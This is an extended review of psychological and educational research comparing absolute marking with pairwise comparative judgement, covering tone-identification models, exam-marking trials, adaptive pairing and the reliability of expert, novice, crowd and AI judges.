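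Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007) by fitting the model to each participant's responses instead of summary graphs, using data from four laboratories. People in all four were more accurate after the largest jumps than after medium ones. The refitted model reproduced this pattern but still underestimated accuracy after large jumps. Stewart therefore revised it so that listeners sometimes compare a stimulus with the one from two trials back, if that one is much closer. In the sequence 9, 1, 10, for example, they might judge the 10 against the 9. This version fitted better, but it was a partial concession to the critics. Stewart acknowledged that if people could compare a stimulus with any earlier one, the model would in effect contain a long-term memory of what each stimulus was like, and suggested that relative and absolute models may be ends of a continuum.

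Unevenly spaced stimuli raised a similar problem, because a given increase in loudness no longer corresponds to a fixed number of labels. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, answered that people could learn the right label for each combination of the previous label and the perceived difference from the previous stimulus. They call this knowledge relative because it doesn't require remembering how any stimulus sounded, but their critics regard it as a long-term memory of the set.

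Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the model more directly by asking people to make the comparisons it is based on. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes each differed from the one before. Even when the same line appeared twice in a row, only 35% of their answers were correct, and for the larger jumps they did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues infer that people rarely, if ever, label lines in this way, and probably compare each one with remembered examples of the whole set.

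Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their task differed slightly from the one in the model. Their students learned the size of each jump after answering but never the label of the line, and the model may describe a process that people cannot carry out deliberately. Still, it is hard to see why someone who relies on the previous line would so often fail to notice when it was shown again. On balance, the evidence is somewhat against Laming's strongest claim, that absolute judgment does not exist, but there is much better support for the weaker claim that labels depend heavily on recent stimuli.

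The students in this experiment had to report the size of a change, not which line was longer. Saying how much two things differ may be much harder than saying which is greater. This is a reason to be cautious about the labels Meta collected, since its annotators chose the better response and then rated how much better it was. The comparison is loose, because Meta's annotators could look back at both responses, while the students had to remember a line they could no longer see.

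### From tones to essays

In education, advocates of replacing marks with pairwise comparisons often cite Thurstone and Laming. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) examines these advocates' claims that people are better at comparing than at making absolute judgements, and that rankings built from experts' comparisons are therefore valid.

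They find that advocates rarely cite evidence other than Laming for the first claim, and tend to quote only half of what Laming wrote. Laming said that all judgments are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can say which of two things is greater but not much more. Laming thought people were better at comparison, but did not think they were good at it, and warned that people with no objective basis for a judgment can be swayed by the slightest suggestion. Laming advised limiting examinations to questions that markers can score objectively, which gives little support to comparing essays.

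Kelly and colleagues also doubt that the theory applies to such long pieces of work. Thurstone used handwriting samples and short statements, which a judge can take in almost at once. Someone comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may instead judge each against their own standard for a good essay. They would then be making the kind of absolute judgment that comparison was supposed to avoid.

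The crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues somewhat support this doubt, since comparing helped most with circles and piano notes and little or not at all with paragraphs and taglines.

Laming accepts that results from tones need not carry over to exam scripts, but points out that the teachers who mark scripts could also take part in the tone experiments. Any difference in results must therefore come from the material. One obvious difference is that essays vary in many ways at once. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli*, a study of lines and letters, starts from the fact that people can identify only a handful of line lengths but thousands of letters and words. Dodds and colleagues give the example that someone who could name seven widths and seven heights could potentially name 49 rectangles.

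So there is no reason to think that a teacher can distinguish only five essays. Grading an essay takes more than recognising it, though, because the teacher has to reduce argument, evidence and style to one number, and the limit on naming may apply again there. Comparing essays is also harder than comparing tones, which are judged only on pitch. One essay may have the better argument and the other the better evidence, so the judge has to decide which counts for more.

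### The dispute over validity

Kelly and colleagues also criticise the claim that comparisons are valid because they pool the views of experts. They quote the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt, who asked whether agreement among many judges wasn't the best evidence for validity anyone could want. They object that advocates seldom define an expert, and that some claim to value a range of expert opinion but remove judges who disagree with the rest. They also cite a study in which teachers and students separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Both groups produced highly reliable rankings, with estimates of 0.874 for the teachers and 0.893 for the students, but the teachers favoured scientific explanation while the students favoured factual recall. It was impossible to tell from the reliability estimates which group was right, and the students had the slightly higher estimate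 despite knowing less.

In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) reply that they never held this view, although Kelly and colleagues had cited their work as an example of it. They agree that pooled expert opinion alone would be a weak basis for reform, and say this is why their group has spent years checking comparison-based scores against tests, marks and teachers' estimates. The scores generally correlated only modestly with established tests of mathematical understanding. Jones and Inglis attribute this partly to weaknesses in the tests. Correlations with marks were positive and often high.

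Researchers also looked for signs that judges were rewarding the wrong thing. Numeracy predicted how well secondary school pupils' mathematics fared in the comparisons, but skill in written communication did not. Among primary school pupils, both did. In another study, expert judges said that untidy presentation had counted against a piece of work. So surface features can affect comparisons even when the judges know the subject, though the results for secondary pupils suggest they don't always.

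This is a good answer to the charge that researchers had taken validity for granted. Jones and Inglis do not address the other claim, that people are better at comparing, which their own earlier work had called "a well-established psychological principle". The principle has strong support for tones and lines, at least if it means that people can detect much finer differences than they can label, but the case for essays has to rest on trials with essays.

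### A quality that everyone can perceive

Even if the results for tones carried over to essays, they would apply only to judges who can perceive the quality being judged. Participants in absolute identification experiments can hear pitch and see length. In the impression model's terms, their sensitivity to the quality is high, but they lack a dependable way to turn an impression into a number, and comparison helps because it doesn't require one.

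Unlike a listener judging tones, someone who cannot follow a proof may have no impression of its validity to turn into a number, and seeing a second proof beside it does not give them one. Making the tones harder to tell apart would not reproduce this problem. Listeners make more mistakes when tones are very close together, but those mistakes are largely random, so pooling many answers would reduce them.

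In a closer test, a listener who could hear loudness but not pitch would have to say which of two tones was higher. This listener would be in the same position as annotators who can judge two technical answers only by their length.

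## Exam trials that set comparison against marking

In England, a single examiner usually marks each exam essay against a detailed mark scheme, and another examiner might have given it a different mark. Exam boards would like more consistent results, so researchers have run trials in which examiners compare real exam answers instead of marking them. The judges in these trials were all also able to grade the work, so the trials test whether the advantage of comparison in judging tones and lines carries over to essays when the judge understands them.

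### From pairs to scores

The organisers of a comparison exercise upload anonymous scripts to a website, which shows each judge two at a time. *Rank ordering versus marking*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, describes a trial for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, in which examiners saw two history answers side by side and clicked on the better one. Each examiner judged 60 random pairs.

Every script has to appear in several pairs, and a chain of comparisons has to connect any script to any other. A computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' choices. This gives each script a score and a standard error, which shows how uncertain the score is. The organisers also look for judges whose choices often contradict the scores, and may remove them.

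Researchers usually measure the reliability of the scores with scale separation reliability (SSR):

SSR = 1 − MSE / SD²

SD² is the variance of the scripts' scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. SSR therefore estimates the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and every standard error is 0.6, SSR is 1 − 0.36/2.25, or 0.84.

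Like Thurstone's scale, SSR cannot distinguish quality from a preference all the judges share. If they all favour neat handwriting, the scores spread out and SSR goes up, just as it would if the scripts differed more in quality.

### Pairs, packs and simplified marking

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested comparison against two other methods that combine several examiners' judgments. They recruited 15 examiners who normally mark GCSE English Language, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. They took 450 handwritten essays from a real 2019 exam and divided them into three sets of 150 with the same spread of original marks.

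The examiners compared pairs of essays from one set and ranked packs of ten from another. Ten of the examiners marked the remaining set with a simplified scheme called levels-only marking. The usual scheme describes several levels of performance, each with a range of marks. Under levels-only marking, examiners pick one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, so they don't have to decide between, say, 13 and 14 marks.

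As an external check, Walland and Benton correlated the scores with each student's mark for a similar essay in another exam paper. They also removed some of the judgments at random to see how having fewer would affect the results.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
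| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

With about 19 judgments per essay, comparison scores predicted the mark on the other essay better than the original marks did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.64 on the same set. The difference was statistically significant, but comparison took nearly four times as long as detailed marking. In roughly the time detailed marking takes, examiners could make only four to six comparisons per essay, and the resulting scores predicted the other mark about as well as a single detailed mark did.

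Three examiners using the simplified scheme took 157 hours per 1,000 essays, only 5% longer than one examiner using the full scheme. Their average mark correlated at 0.71 with the other essay, compared with 0.63 for the original marks on that set, and this difference was also significant.

The reliability figures are not strictly comparable across methods. Each method scores essays on a different scale, and Walland and Benton calculated reliability differently for levels-only marking. They had no reliability figure of their own for detailed marking, so they used a range from earlier research. The essays also differed, and the correlations for the three new methods did not differ significantly from one another. Simplified marking gave similar results to the full set of comparisons in much less of the examiners' time, not counting training, but the trial doesn't show that it is more accurate.

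For pairs and packs, Walland and Benton used SD² / (SD² + MSE) instead of SSR, because a simulation showed it to be more accurate for their data. With the full set of comparisons, the two formulas give similar results, 0.84 for SSR and 0.87 for their measure. With four judgments per essay, their measure is 0.38, but SSR is −0.62, which is impossible for a share of variation.

Three packs per essay gave a reliability of 0.80, more than double the figure for four comparisons, but the correlation with the other essay was slightly lower. This may be partly due to the set of essays, whose original marks were also the weakest predictors. Even so, judging by reliability alone, one would have expected the packs to predict far better.

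The check on individual judges has a similar weakness. It can detect a judge who disagrees with the others, but it would miss one who skims and reaches the usual verdict. Examiners' median times per pair ranged from 38 seconds to about six and a half minutes, and the check flagged only one examiner, whose median was five and a half minutes.

### Ofqual's trial with history answers

The Ofqual trial used source-based questions from three AS history papers, which students usually take at about 17. These questions were among the least reliably marked on their papers. For each question, teams of 12 to 15 examiners compared pairs of answers and also ranked all 60, using six or seven anchors (items of known standard) to help with the ranking. The marks came from a parallel study in which six to eight examiners marked the same answers.

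Ranking was no more reliable than marking. On average, an examiner's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the principal examiner's, compared with 0.57 for marks, and the difference was not significant. The combined results from each method (ranking, comparing and marking) predicted students' marks on another history paper about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58.

The comparisons had an SSR of 0.87 to 0.88, while the marks of any two examiners had an average correlation of only 0.53. This looks like a large advantage for comparison, but the correlation describes single examiners and the SSR describes scores that pool more than 20 judgments per answer. The Spearman–Brown formula allows a fairer comparison. It estimates the reliability of an average of n markers from the correlation r between any two of them:

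n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.53, the average of seven markers has a reliability of about 0.89, almost the same as the comparisons.

Holmes and colleagues were more optimistic than Walland and Benton about how long comparison takes. For one of the questions, they estimated that about four comparisons per answer predicted scores on the other paper as well as one marker's mark did, and that five did as well as marks from two markers. Five comparisons would take 12.5 minutes per answer, compared with up to 30 minutes for two markers.

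These savings are doubtful because nobody had timed the marking. Holmes and colleagues assumed that it took about as long as ranking, and the examiners reported spending anywhere from 4 to 40 hours on ranking. The Bradley–Terry model also came close to failing with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need more of them to be safe. Walland and Benton's timings deserve more weight because software recorded them for all three new methods, although their figure for detailed marking was an estimate from exam records. Both trials suggest that about four to six comparisons are worth one mark.

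### How many comparisons are enough

Other exercises show how many comparisons a reliable ranking requires. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, combined results from 49 assessments and found that reliability reaches 0.70 with 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work and 0.90 with 26 to 37. Each further gain takes more comparisons than the last, because standard errors shrink slowly as comparisons accumulate. Assessments with expert or peer judges were more likely than those with novices to reach a plateau, where many extra comparisons add little reliability.

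Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, are more lenient and say that 10 comparisons per piece are generally enough. But they also recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. With 10 comparisons each, Walland and Benton's essays reached an SSR of only 0.66, and it took 16 to get above 0.8.

### Where the advantage comes from

In a comparison exercise, unlike ordinary marking, judges compare scripts instead of grading them, many judges see each script, and a statistical model combines their choices. Benton and Gallacher (2018) separated these differences in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, using 150 GCSE English essays of about 500 words.

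Benton and other researchers had already collected three kinds of data on the same essays. One group of experienced examiners had compared random pairs. Another had compared pairs that an adaptive system chose based on earlier results. Seventeen other markers, who had never marked this exam before, had each marked all the essays.

Benton and Gallacher then used the marks to build an artificial comparison exercise. For every random pair that a judge had compared, they recorded as the winner whichever essay one of the 17 markers had given the higher mark, choosing at random if the marks were tied. A different marker stood in for each judge, so the artificial exercise had the same pairs and the same mixture of people as the real one, but its results came from marks instead of direct comparisons.

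They checked each set of scores against the students' English coursework and their results in English Literature:

| Source of scores | Minutes of judging per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two markers, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
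| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 markers | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as real comparisons did. Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not help people judge them better, and that the benefit comes from collecting many judgments and combining them well. The correlations rest on only 121 to 128 students, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. But the marks did as well as the judges' comparisons even though the markers had less experience of this exam.

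This fits the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which comparing paragraphs had little advantage over grading them. The impression model also predicts this result when the same person grades both essays and the noise is the same in comparing and grading.

Judges took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays, while markers took about 7 minutes to mark one, as estimated from their own reports. Comparison was therefore about four times as fast each time an essay was judged. But it needed so many judgments that it took 23.5 minutes per essay in total. Two markers, with scores adjusted for how each used the scale, matched or slightly beat it in 14 minutes per essay.

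The average mark from all 17 markers predicted the other results best. It used somewhat more markers than the artificial comparisons did, but it also kept the size of the gaps between marks, so Wang and Shah's proof seems to matter somewhat in practice here.

### How much the statistics contribute

To make the adjustment in the table, Benton and Gallacher subtracted each marker's average from the marks that person gave and divided by the standard deviation of those marks, so that harsh and lenient markers were on the same scale. This closed between a third and a half of the gap between one marker and the random comparisons.

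Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, tested the role of statistics by replacing the modelled scores in published comparison studies with raw scores. Reliability and validity fell in only about one fifth of cases.

The two results are compatible. Marks need an adjustment for severity, but severity already cancels out in comparisons, so the model has less to correct there. If every script were compared with every other script equally often, counting wins would give the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. The model matters more when some scripts happen to be compared with stronger ones. Jones's finding therefore weakens the idea that comparison exercises succeed because of elaborate statistics, and leaves the number of judgments as the main explanation.

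### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information, so adaptive systems concentrate on pairs that seem close in quality. Advocates have reported very high reliability with relatively few comparisons. However, Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data.

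Suppose that every judge chooses by tossing a coin. After one round, half the essays have won and half have lost. The system then pairs winners with winners because they appear similar. An essay that wins again gets a particularly high score because it has beaten another winner, even though both results were luck. Lucky essays seldom meet unlucky ones, so few comparisons can show that the two groups are equally good. The scores spread out, which increases SD² and therefore SSR.

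The same problem appeared with real judges in the essays that Benton and Gallacher studied. Adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97 and random pairing gave 0.72, but the adaptive scores predicted both of the students' other results less well. Judges also compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which let researchers correct for the stretched scale. The correction lowered the adaptive SSR to 0.84.

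In response, Digital Assess made its comparison software less adaptive, and No More Marking, which runs the largest comparison platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). The paper warns that current statistical corrections don't remove the bias that adaptive pairing adds. A high SSR from an adaptive exercise is therefore weak evidence even of reliability.

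### Law papers judged in seconds

Adaptive systems are still used. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, used one to reassess 107 exam papers from two third-year law courses at a Norwegian university. All nine examiners were legal professionals who knew the course content. Each examiner made 90 comparisons, so each paper was compared about 15 times. The course coordinators then divided the rankings into grades without seeing the original grades.

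SSR was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law. More than 90% of the new grades were within one grade of the original, but only 49% matched exactly in climate law and 42% in tax law. Since a single examiner had given most of the original grades, a mismatch could come from an error in either method.

Egelandsdal and Færstad therefore asked experts to reread the six papers that had moved by two grades or more. Three had risen to an A from a C or a D. The experts found all three well structured but weak in legal reasoning, and graded none above a C. One tax paper was so tidy that it seemed almost schematic, as if the student had memorised the material without understanding it. A paper that had fallen from an A to a C was dense and hard to follow, but the experts graded it at around a B.

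Papers that had moved by one grade showed a similar pattern. Of the 26 that had risen, an expert rated 13 as fluent and readable and 4 as poor on fluency. Of the 25 that had fallen, the expert rated none as fluent and 17 as poor. The expert was looking for features that might explain the changes, which could have influenced these ratings. But several examiners also admitted that structure and presentation had affected their choices more than they intended.

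One reason may be that the examiners did not read the papers in full. The climate law papers were 1,000 to 3,000 words long, yet four of the five examiners had median times of about 90 seconds or less per pair, and two had medians of only 18 to 24 seconds. Reading even two of the shortest papers would take nearly seven minutes at about 300 words a minute, the pace of Benton and Gallacher's judges. Some examiners said they had read only parts of the papers.

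These examiners could grade the work, but anyone who judges two law papers in 20 seconds has to rely almost entirely on surface features. The SSR of 0.89 did not reveal this. However, the examiners knew that their choices would not affect any student, and they might have read more carefully in a real exam.

Slower judging did not guarantee better results. The tax law examiners had to justify each choice in writing, and their median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes per pair. Their ranking still agreed less well with the original grades, though the tax papers were also longer and the exam had a different format.

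Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparison favoured long essays more than marking did. The essays in their study were much shorter than the law papers, and the judges spent long enough on each pair to read both. Together, the two studies suggest that long texts and a large quota of pairs can make experts judge superficially, but that comparison doesn't inevitably do so.

### AI judges in school writing assessment

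The main practical objection to comparison, the number of judgments it requires, matters much less if an AI system makes most of them. In a No More Marking case study of AI marking, a teacher made 26 comparisons, enough to see every essay in the class twice. These were about a tenth of the total, and AI made the rest.

This arrangement can work despite one likely weakness of AI grading. A system that marked weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly would produce the wrong grades, but it could still rank the essays correctly, and comparisons require only the ranking.

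But replacing many examiners with one AI system removes the variety of judges that made pooling worthwhile. If one system makes nine tenths of the comparisons, any style it consistently favours will affect nearly all of them, and SSR will not reveal this.

The teacher's comparisons offer some protection, but two per essay are too few to produce a separate ranking. Walland and Benton found a reliability of only 0.38 even with four judgments per essay. The school could instead count how often the teacher and the AI prefer the same essay. If they agreed on 21 of the 26 pairs, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 91%.

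A company that pooled these choices from many classes could measure the rate much more precisely, but it would still not learn which of the two was right when they disagreed. It would also not learn whether both were rewarding the fluent, well-organised writing that seems to have misled some of the law examiners.

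## Experiments with judges who do not know the subject

The examiners in the exam trials could have graded every script they compared. Education researchers have also asked students, school pupils, online workers and people who had never studied the subject to compare work. Experts usually judged the same work, so their ranking can be used as an imperfect check on the other judges' rankings.

### Calculus scripts and people who never studied calculus

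Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, came closest to testing evaluators who cannot grade the work. First-year mathematics students had 15 minutes and one side of paper to explain how limits, continuity and partial derivatives apply to an unusual function. Three groups then compared 168 of these scripts in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The groups were 193 students from the same course, 20 experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates) and nine novices (social science PhD students who had never studied calculus).

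To measure reliability, Jones and Alcock split the experts at random into two groups and correlated the groups' rankings, and did the same with the students. The correlation was 0.86 for the experts and 0.72 for the students. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77. The novices' correlated with the experts' at 0.64, higher than Jones and Alcock had expected.

These correlations are easier to interpret as agreement on pairs. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, they put a random pair of scripts in the same order with probability

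1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. Chance gives 50%. A correlation of 0.64 gives 72%, 0.77 gives 78% and 0.86 gives 83%. The novices were therefore much closer to the students than to guessing. The students' 0.77 also averages two groups' rankings, so it draws on twice as many judgments as the novices made. One group of students would have correlated with the experts at about 0.71.

The novices also had the highest scale separation reliability (SSR) of any group, at 0.97, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two expert groups and 0.86 and 0.73 for the two student groups. Adaptive pairing inflates SSR, but the software used it for every group. The novices' figure may also be high because only nine people made all of the group's judgements. Still, selecting judges by SSR would have favored the novices, who knew no calculus, over the experts.

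In interviews, the experts cited both the mathematics and the presentation when explaining their choices, while the novices mentioned only presentation. One novice preferred a script for its clear diagrams and admitted to not really understanding the maths. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a rough measure of how much the student had written. File size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the novices' scores.

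Length alone does not explain the novices' agreement with the experts. The novices agreed with the experts on 72% of pairs, while a judge who always chose the larger file would have agreed on about 65%. After removing the part of both sets of scores that file size predicts, the novices' scores still correlate with the experts' at roughly 0.55. The remaining agreement could come from diagrams and layout, or from some sense of which explanations were coherent. File size is a crude measure of length, though, so the true contribution of length may be larger.

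The students had a different weakness. One complained that at least half the scripts they had read described the function as continuous everywhere, which is false, and that people who believed this would probably mark a correct answer wrong. In 29 comparisons, the software accidentally showed students their own script, and they preferred it every time. Jones and Alcock removed these choices from the analysis.

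### Short texts without handwriting or diagrams

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, used texts with far fewer surface features. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain, in 40 words or fewer, what mathematicians mean by proof, and typeset all the answers identically. Two groups compared the answers: 29 mathematicians and 10 educated people who had not studied mathematics past age 16.

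Davies and colleagues repeatedly split each group of judges in half and correlated the two halves' rankings. The median correlation was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the non-mathematicians. SSR was 0.83 for the mathematicians and 0.66 for the non-mathematicians. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.54, which implies that the groups would order about 68% of pairs the same way.

Davies and colleagues conclude that the non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking, and that the mathematicians must have been judging mathematical content rather than prose quality. The mathematicians favoured answers that described a proof as an argument or a chain of reasoning, and they generally ranked other mathematicians' answers above the students'.

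However, the non-mathematicians may have used much the same criteria as the mathematicians, but less consistently. The split-half figures understate the reliability of the full rankings because each half of a group made only half the judgments. Correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.81 for the mathematicians and 0.56 for the others. Even if both groups had exactly the same idea of a good answer, the expected correlation between their rankings would be only about √(0.81 × 0.56), or 0.67. The actual correlation was 0.54, about 80% of that. This rough calculation suggests that the non-mathematicians' main problem was noise, which extra judges would reduce.

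The task also required little mathematics, because the non-mathematicians were reading plain sentences about proof rather than checking whether a proof was valid. The mathematicians' favourite answer began "A logically coherent argument establishing the truth of an assertion", and a careful reader needs no mathematics to see that this is well put.

The calculus novices chose very consistently, apparently by appearance, while the outsiders who read typeset explanations had few visual cues and often disagreed. This suggests that handwriting, length and diagrams gave the novices a shared basis for choosing, but the two studies also differed in topic and in how they measured reliability.

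### Whether non-experts do better by comparing than by scoring

Neither experiment shows that comparison helped the outsiders, because nobody asked them to grade the work. *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (Jones and Wheadon, 2015) tested both comparison and grading with 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 at three English schools. The pupils judged 24 answers that pupils at another school had written to a question about ordering fractions by size.

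Within each school, Jones and Wheadon randomly assigned pupils to one of two tasks, both without detailed criteria. Some saw pairs of answers and chose the one that showed better understanding of fractions. The others saw one answer at a time and rated it with a slider, from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better").

| | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 76 | 81 |
| Judgments | 1,983 | 1,812 |
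| Average correlation between schools | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Correlation with experts | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with predicted exam grades | 0.72 | −0.03 |

The last row covers the 14 answers written by older pupils. For the experts' rankings, eight mathematics educators compared the answers and one scored them. That expert's scores correlated at 0.70 with the other experts' comparisons, so relying on one scorer does not explain the poor result.

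This is a far larger advantage for comparison than Shah and colleagues found in their crowd experiments, and ordinary difficulty with a scale cannot easily explain it. Each school's average scores came from more than 20 ratings per answer. If any two pupils' ratings had correlated at even 0.1, the average of 25 pupils would have had a reliability of about 0.74. The pupils' ratings must have contained almost no information about the answers, even though classmates who compared the answers could tell better from worse. Perhaps the raters did not know what the numbers meant or did not take the slider seriously.

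Students in other studies have scored work much more successfully. Jones and Wheadon cite a review of peer assessment that includes 17 studies in which students gave overall marks without criteria. Their marks correlated with tutors' marks at 0.72 on average. Jones and Wheadon also describe a seventh-grade class whose marks on a biology test correlated with the teacher's at 0.905. Those pupils had practice in marking and used criteria that students had written. Jones and Wheadon say they do not regard their slider as a substitute for the usual methods of peer marking. Their experiment is good evidence that comparison can work where an unexplained scale fails, but not that pupils are generally unable to grade.

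The pupils who compared the answers also had some advantages. They had enough schooling to follow the question, and each had a strip of paper showing the fractions in the correct order, so they could check part of every answer. The lowest-achieving mathematics class in each school did not take part. Each answer appeared in about 165 comparisons. Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, acknowledges that researchers typically collect many times more judgments from peers than from experts and thinks this largely explains why peers do so well.

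Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*, found a smaller advantage for comparisons. They recruited about 40 online workers to judge answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some workers saw one answer and said whether it was correct. Others saw a correct answer beside an incorrect one and chose the more correct one. The workers were right 73% of the time when judging single answers and 86% when comparing two. Agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

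Much of this gain comes from seeing both answers. Under signal detection theory, an unbiased judge who is right 73% of the time on single items should be right 81% of the time when choosing between a correct item and an incorrect one. That accounts for about 8 of the 13 percentage points. The workers could also check each answer against the passage, so they were not judging work beyond their understanding.

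In a second experiment by Henkel and Hills, about 250 workers listened to children reading aloud and judged how expressive and natural the reading sounded. Pairwise comparison again improved agreement, from 0.70 to 0.78. There was no correct answer, so this shows only that the comparisons were more reliable.

### Crowd judges and essays

Crowd judges have produced both their best and some of their weakest results on essays. The best came from Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2025), in *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*. They recruited 37 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. The judges compared pairs of essays from a set of 50 that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and chose the essay in each pair that they thought was by the more advanced speaker.

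After 370 comparisons, SSR was 0.944, though Thwaites and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive pairing probably inflated this figure. Stronger evidence is that the Prolific judges' ranking correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from an earlier study in which linguists compared the same essays. This implies that the two rankings put about 86% of pairs in the same order. Only 7.5% of the Prolific judges had training in assessing writing, compared with more than half of the linguists. The Prolific comparisons took about 12 hours to collect and cost £336.

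Thwaites and colleagues think the task was relatively easy because the essays ranged from beginner to advanced level. They also suggest that native speakers have read enough English to recognise successful writing. These judges lacked training in assessment but knew the language, so they were more like programmers who have never marked a programming exam than people who cannot read code.

Crossley, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, had less success with 400 essays. They considered 92% of the crowd's ratings sufficiently reliable and found that the judges' alignment with the overall ranking was 67.9%. But the crowd's scores correlated with expert ratings at only 0.397, which implies that the crowd and the experts would put about 63% of pairs in the same order. The calculus novices did not understand what they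 were reading, yet they agreed more closely with their experts.

The experts and the crowd seem to have responded to similar things. Crossley and colleagues used linguistic features of the essays to predict each group's scores, and found that similar features explained around 30–35% of the variation in both sets. They emphasise this similarity, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and a correlation of 0.397 is too low for the crowd to replace the experts.

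A narrower range of quality might explain why this crowd did worse than the Prolific judges, because it lowers correlations even if the judges' skill stays the same. If the errors in a group's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the essays' true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the scores correlate with quality at 2/√5, or 0.89. If the standard deviation of quality is 1 instead, the correlation falls to 1/√2, or 0.71. Errors of the same size change the order of the essays more often when the essays are closer in quality.

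Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024) tested harder sets of essays in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, using judges who were mostly linguists. The essays ranged roughly from upper intermediate to advanced and averaged about 570 to 610 words, more than twice as long as the earlier ones. After about 25 comparisons per essay, SSR was only about 0.82. The rankings correlated at about 0.67 with scores from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each.

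Thwaites and colleagues suspect that the narrower range mattered more than the length, but they changed both together. They also used nearly random pairing instead of the adaptive pairing in the study with linguists, which should lower SSR by itself. Agreement with rubric grades hardly changed on one of the harder sets, where the grades explained 52% of the variation in the essays' ranks, but fell to 43% on the other. The figure for the easier essays was 50% when linguists judged them and 53% when the Prolific crowd did. The comparison is loose because the two rubrics used different scales, but it makes the effect of range less clear than it seems from the fall in SSR.

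The Prolific study mentions further work on essays of more similar quality. Crowd judges' rankings could still agree with rubric scores as well as linguists' rankings did, but the crowds needed more comparisons, as one would expect if their errors were mostly random.

A crowd may produce a similar ranking without judging the same qualities. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had crowd judges, members of the linguistics community and trained raters compare the same 25 essays and comment on every choice. They concluded from the comments that the three groups' rankings were not equally valid as assessments of the essays.

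### How irrelevant features affect experts

The calculus study suggests that appearance influenced the novices, but stronger scripts also tended to be longer, so appearance and quality are hard to separate. To measure the effect of a surface feature, researchers need two versions of the same work that differ only in that feature. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) did this with a physical education exam that pupils in England take at about 16.

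For most of the features, volunteers copied out each script twice, once faithfully and once with a single change. To test handwriting, they copied hard-to-read scripts in a clearer hand. None of the changes should have earned a pupil extra marks. There were ten scripts for each feature, all from an exam marked out of 60. Ten experienced examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four, and no examiner saw both versions of a script.

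| Change to the script | Approximate effect in marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −5.2 | 0.026 |
| Clearer handwriting | +4.65 | 0.054 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.25 | 0.444 |
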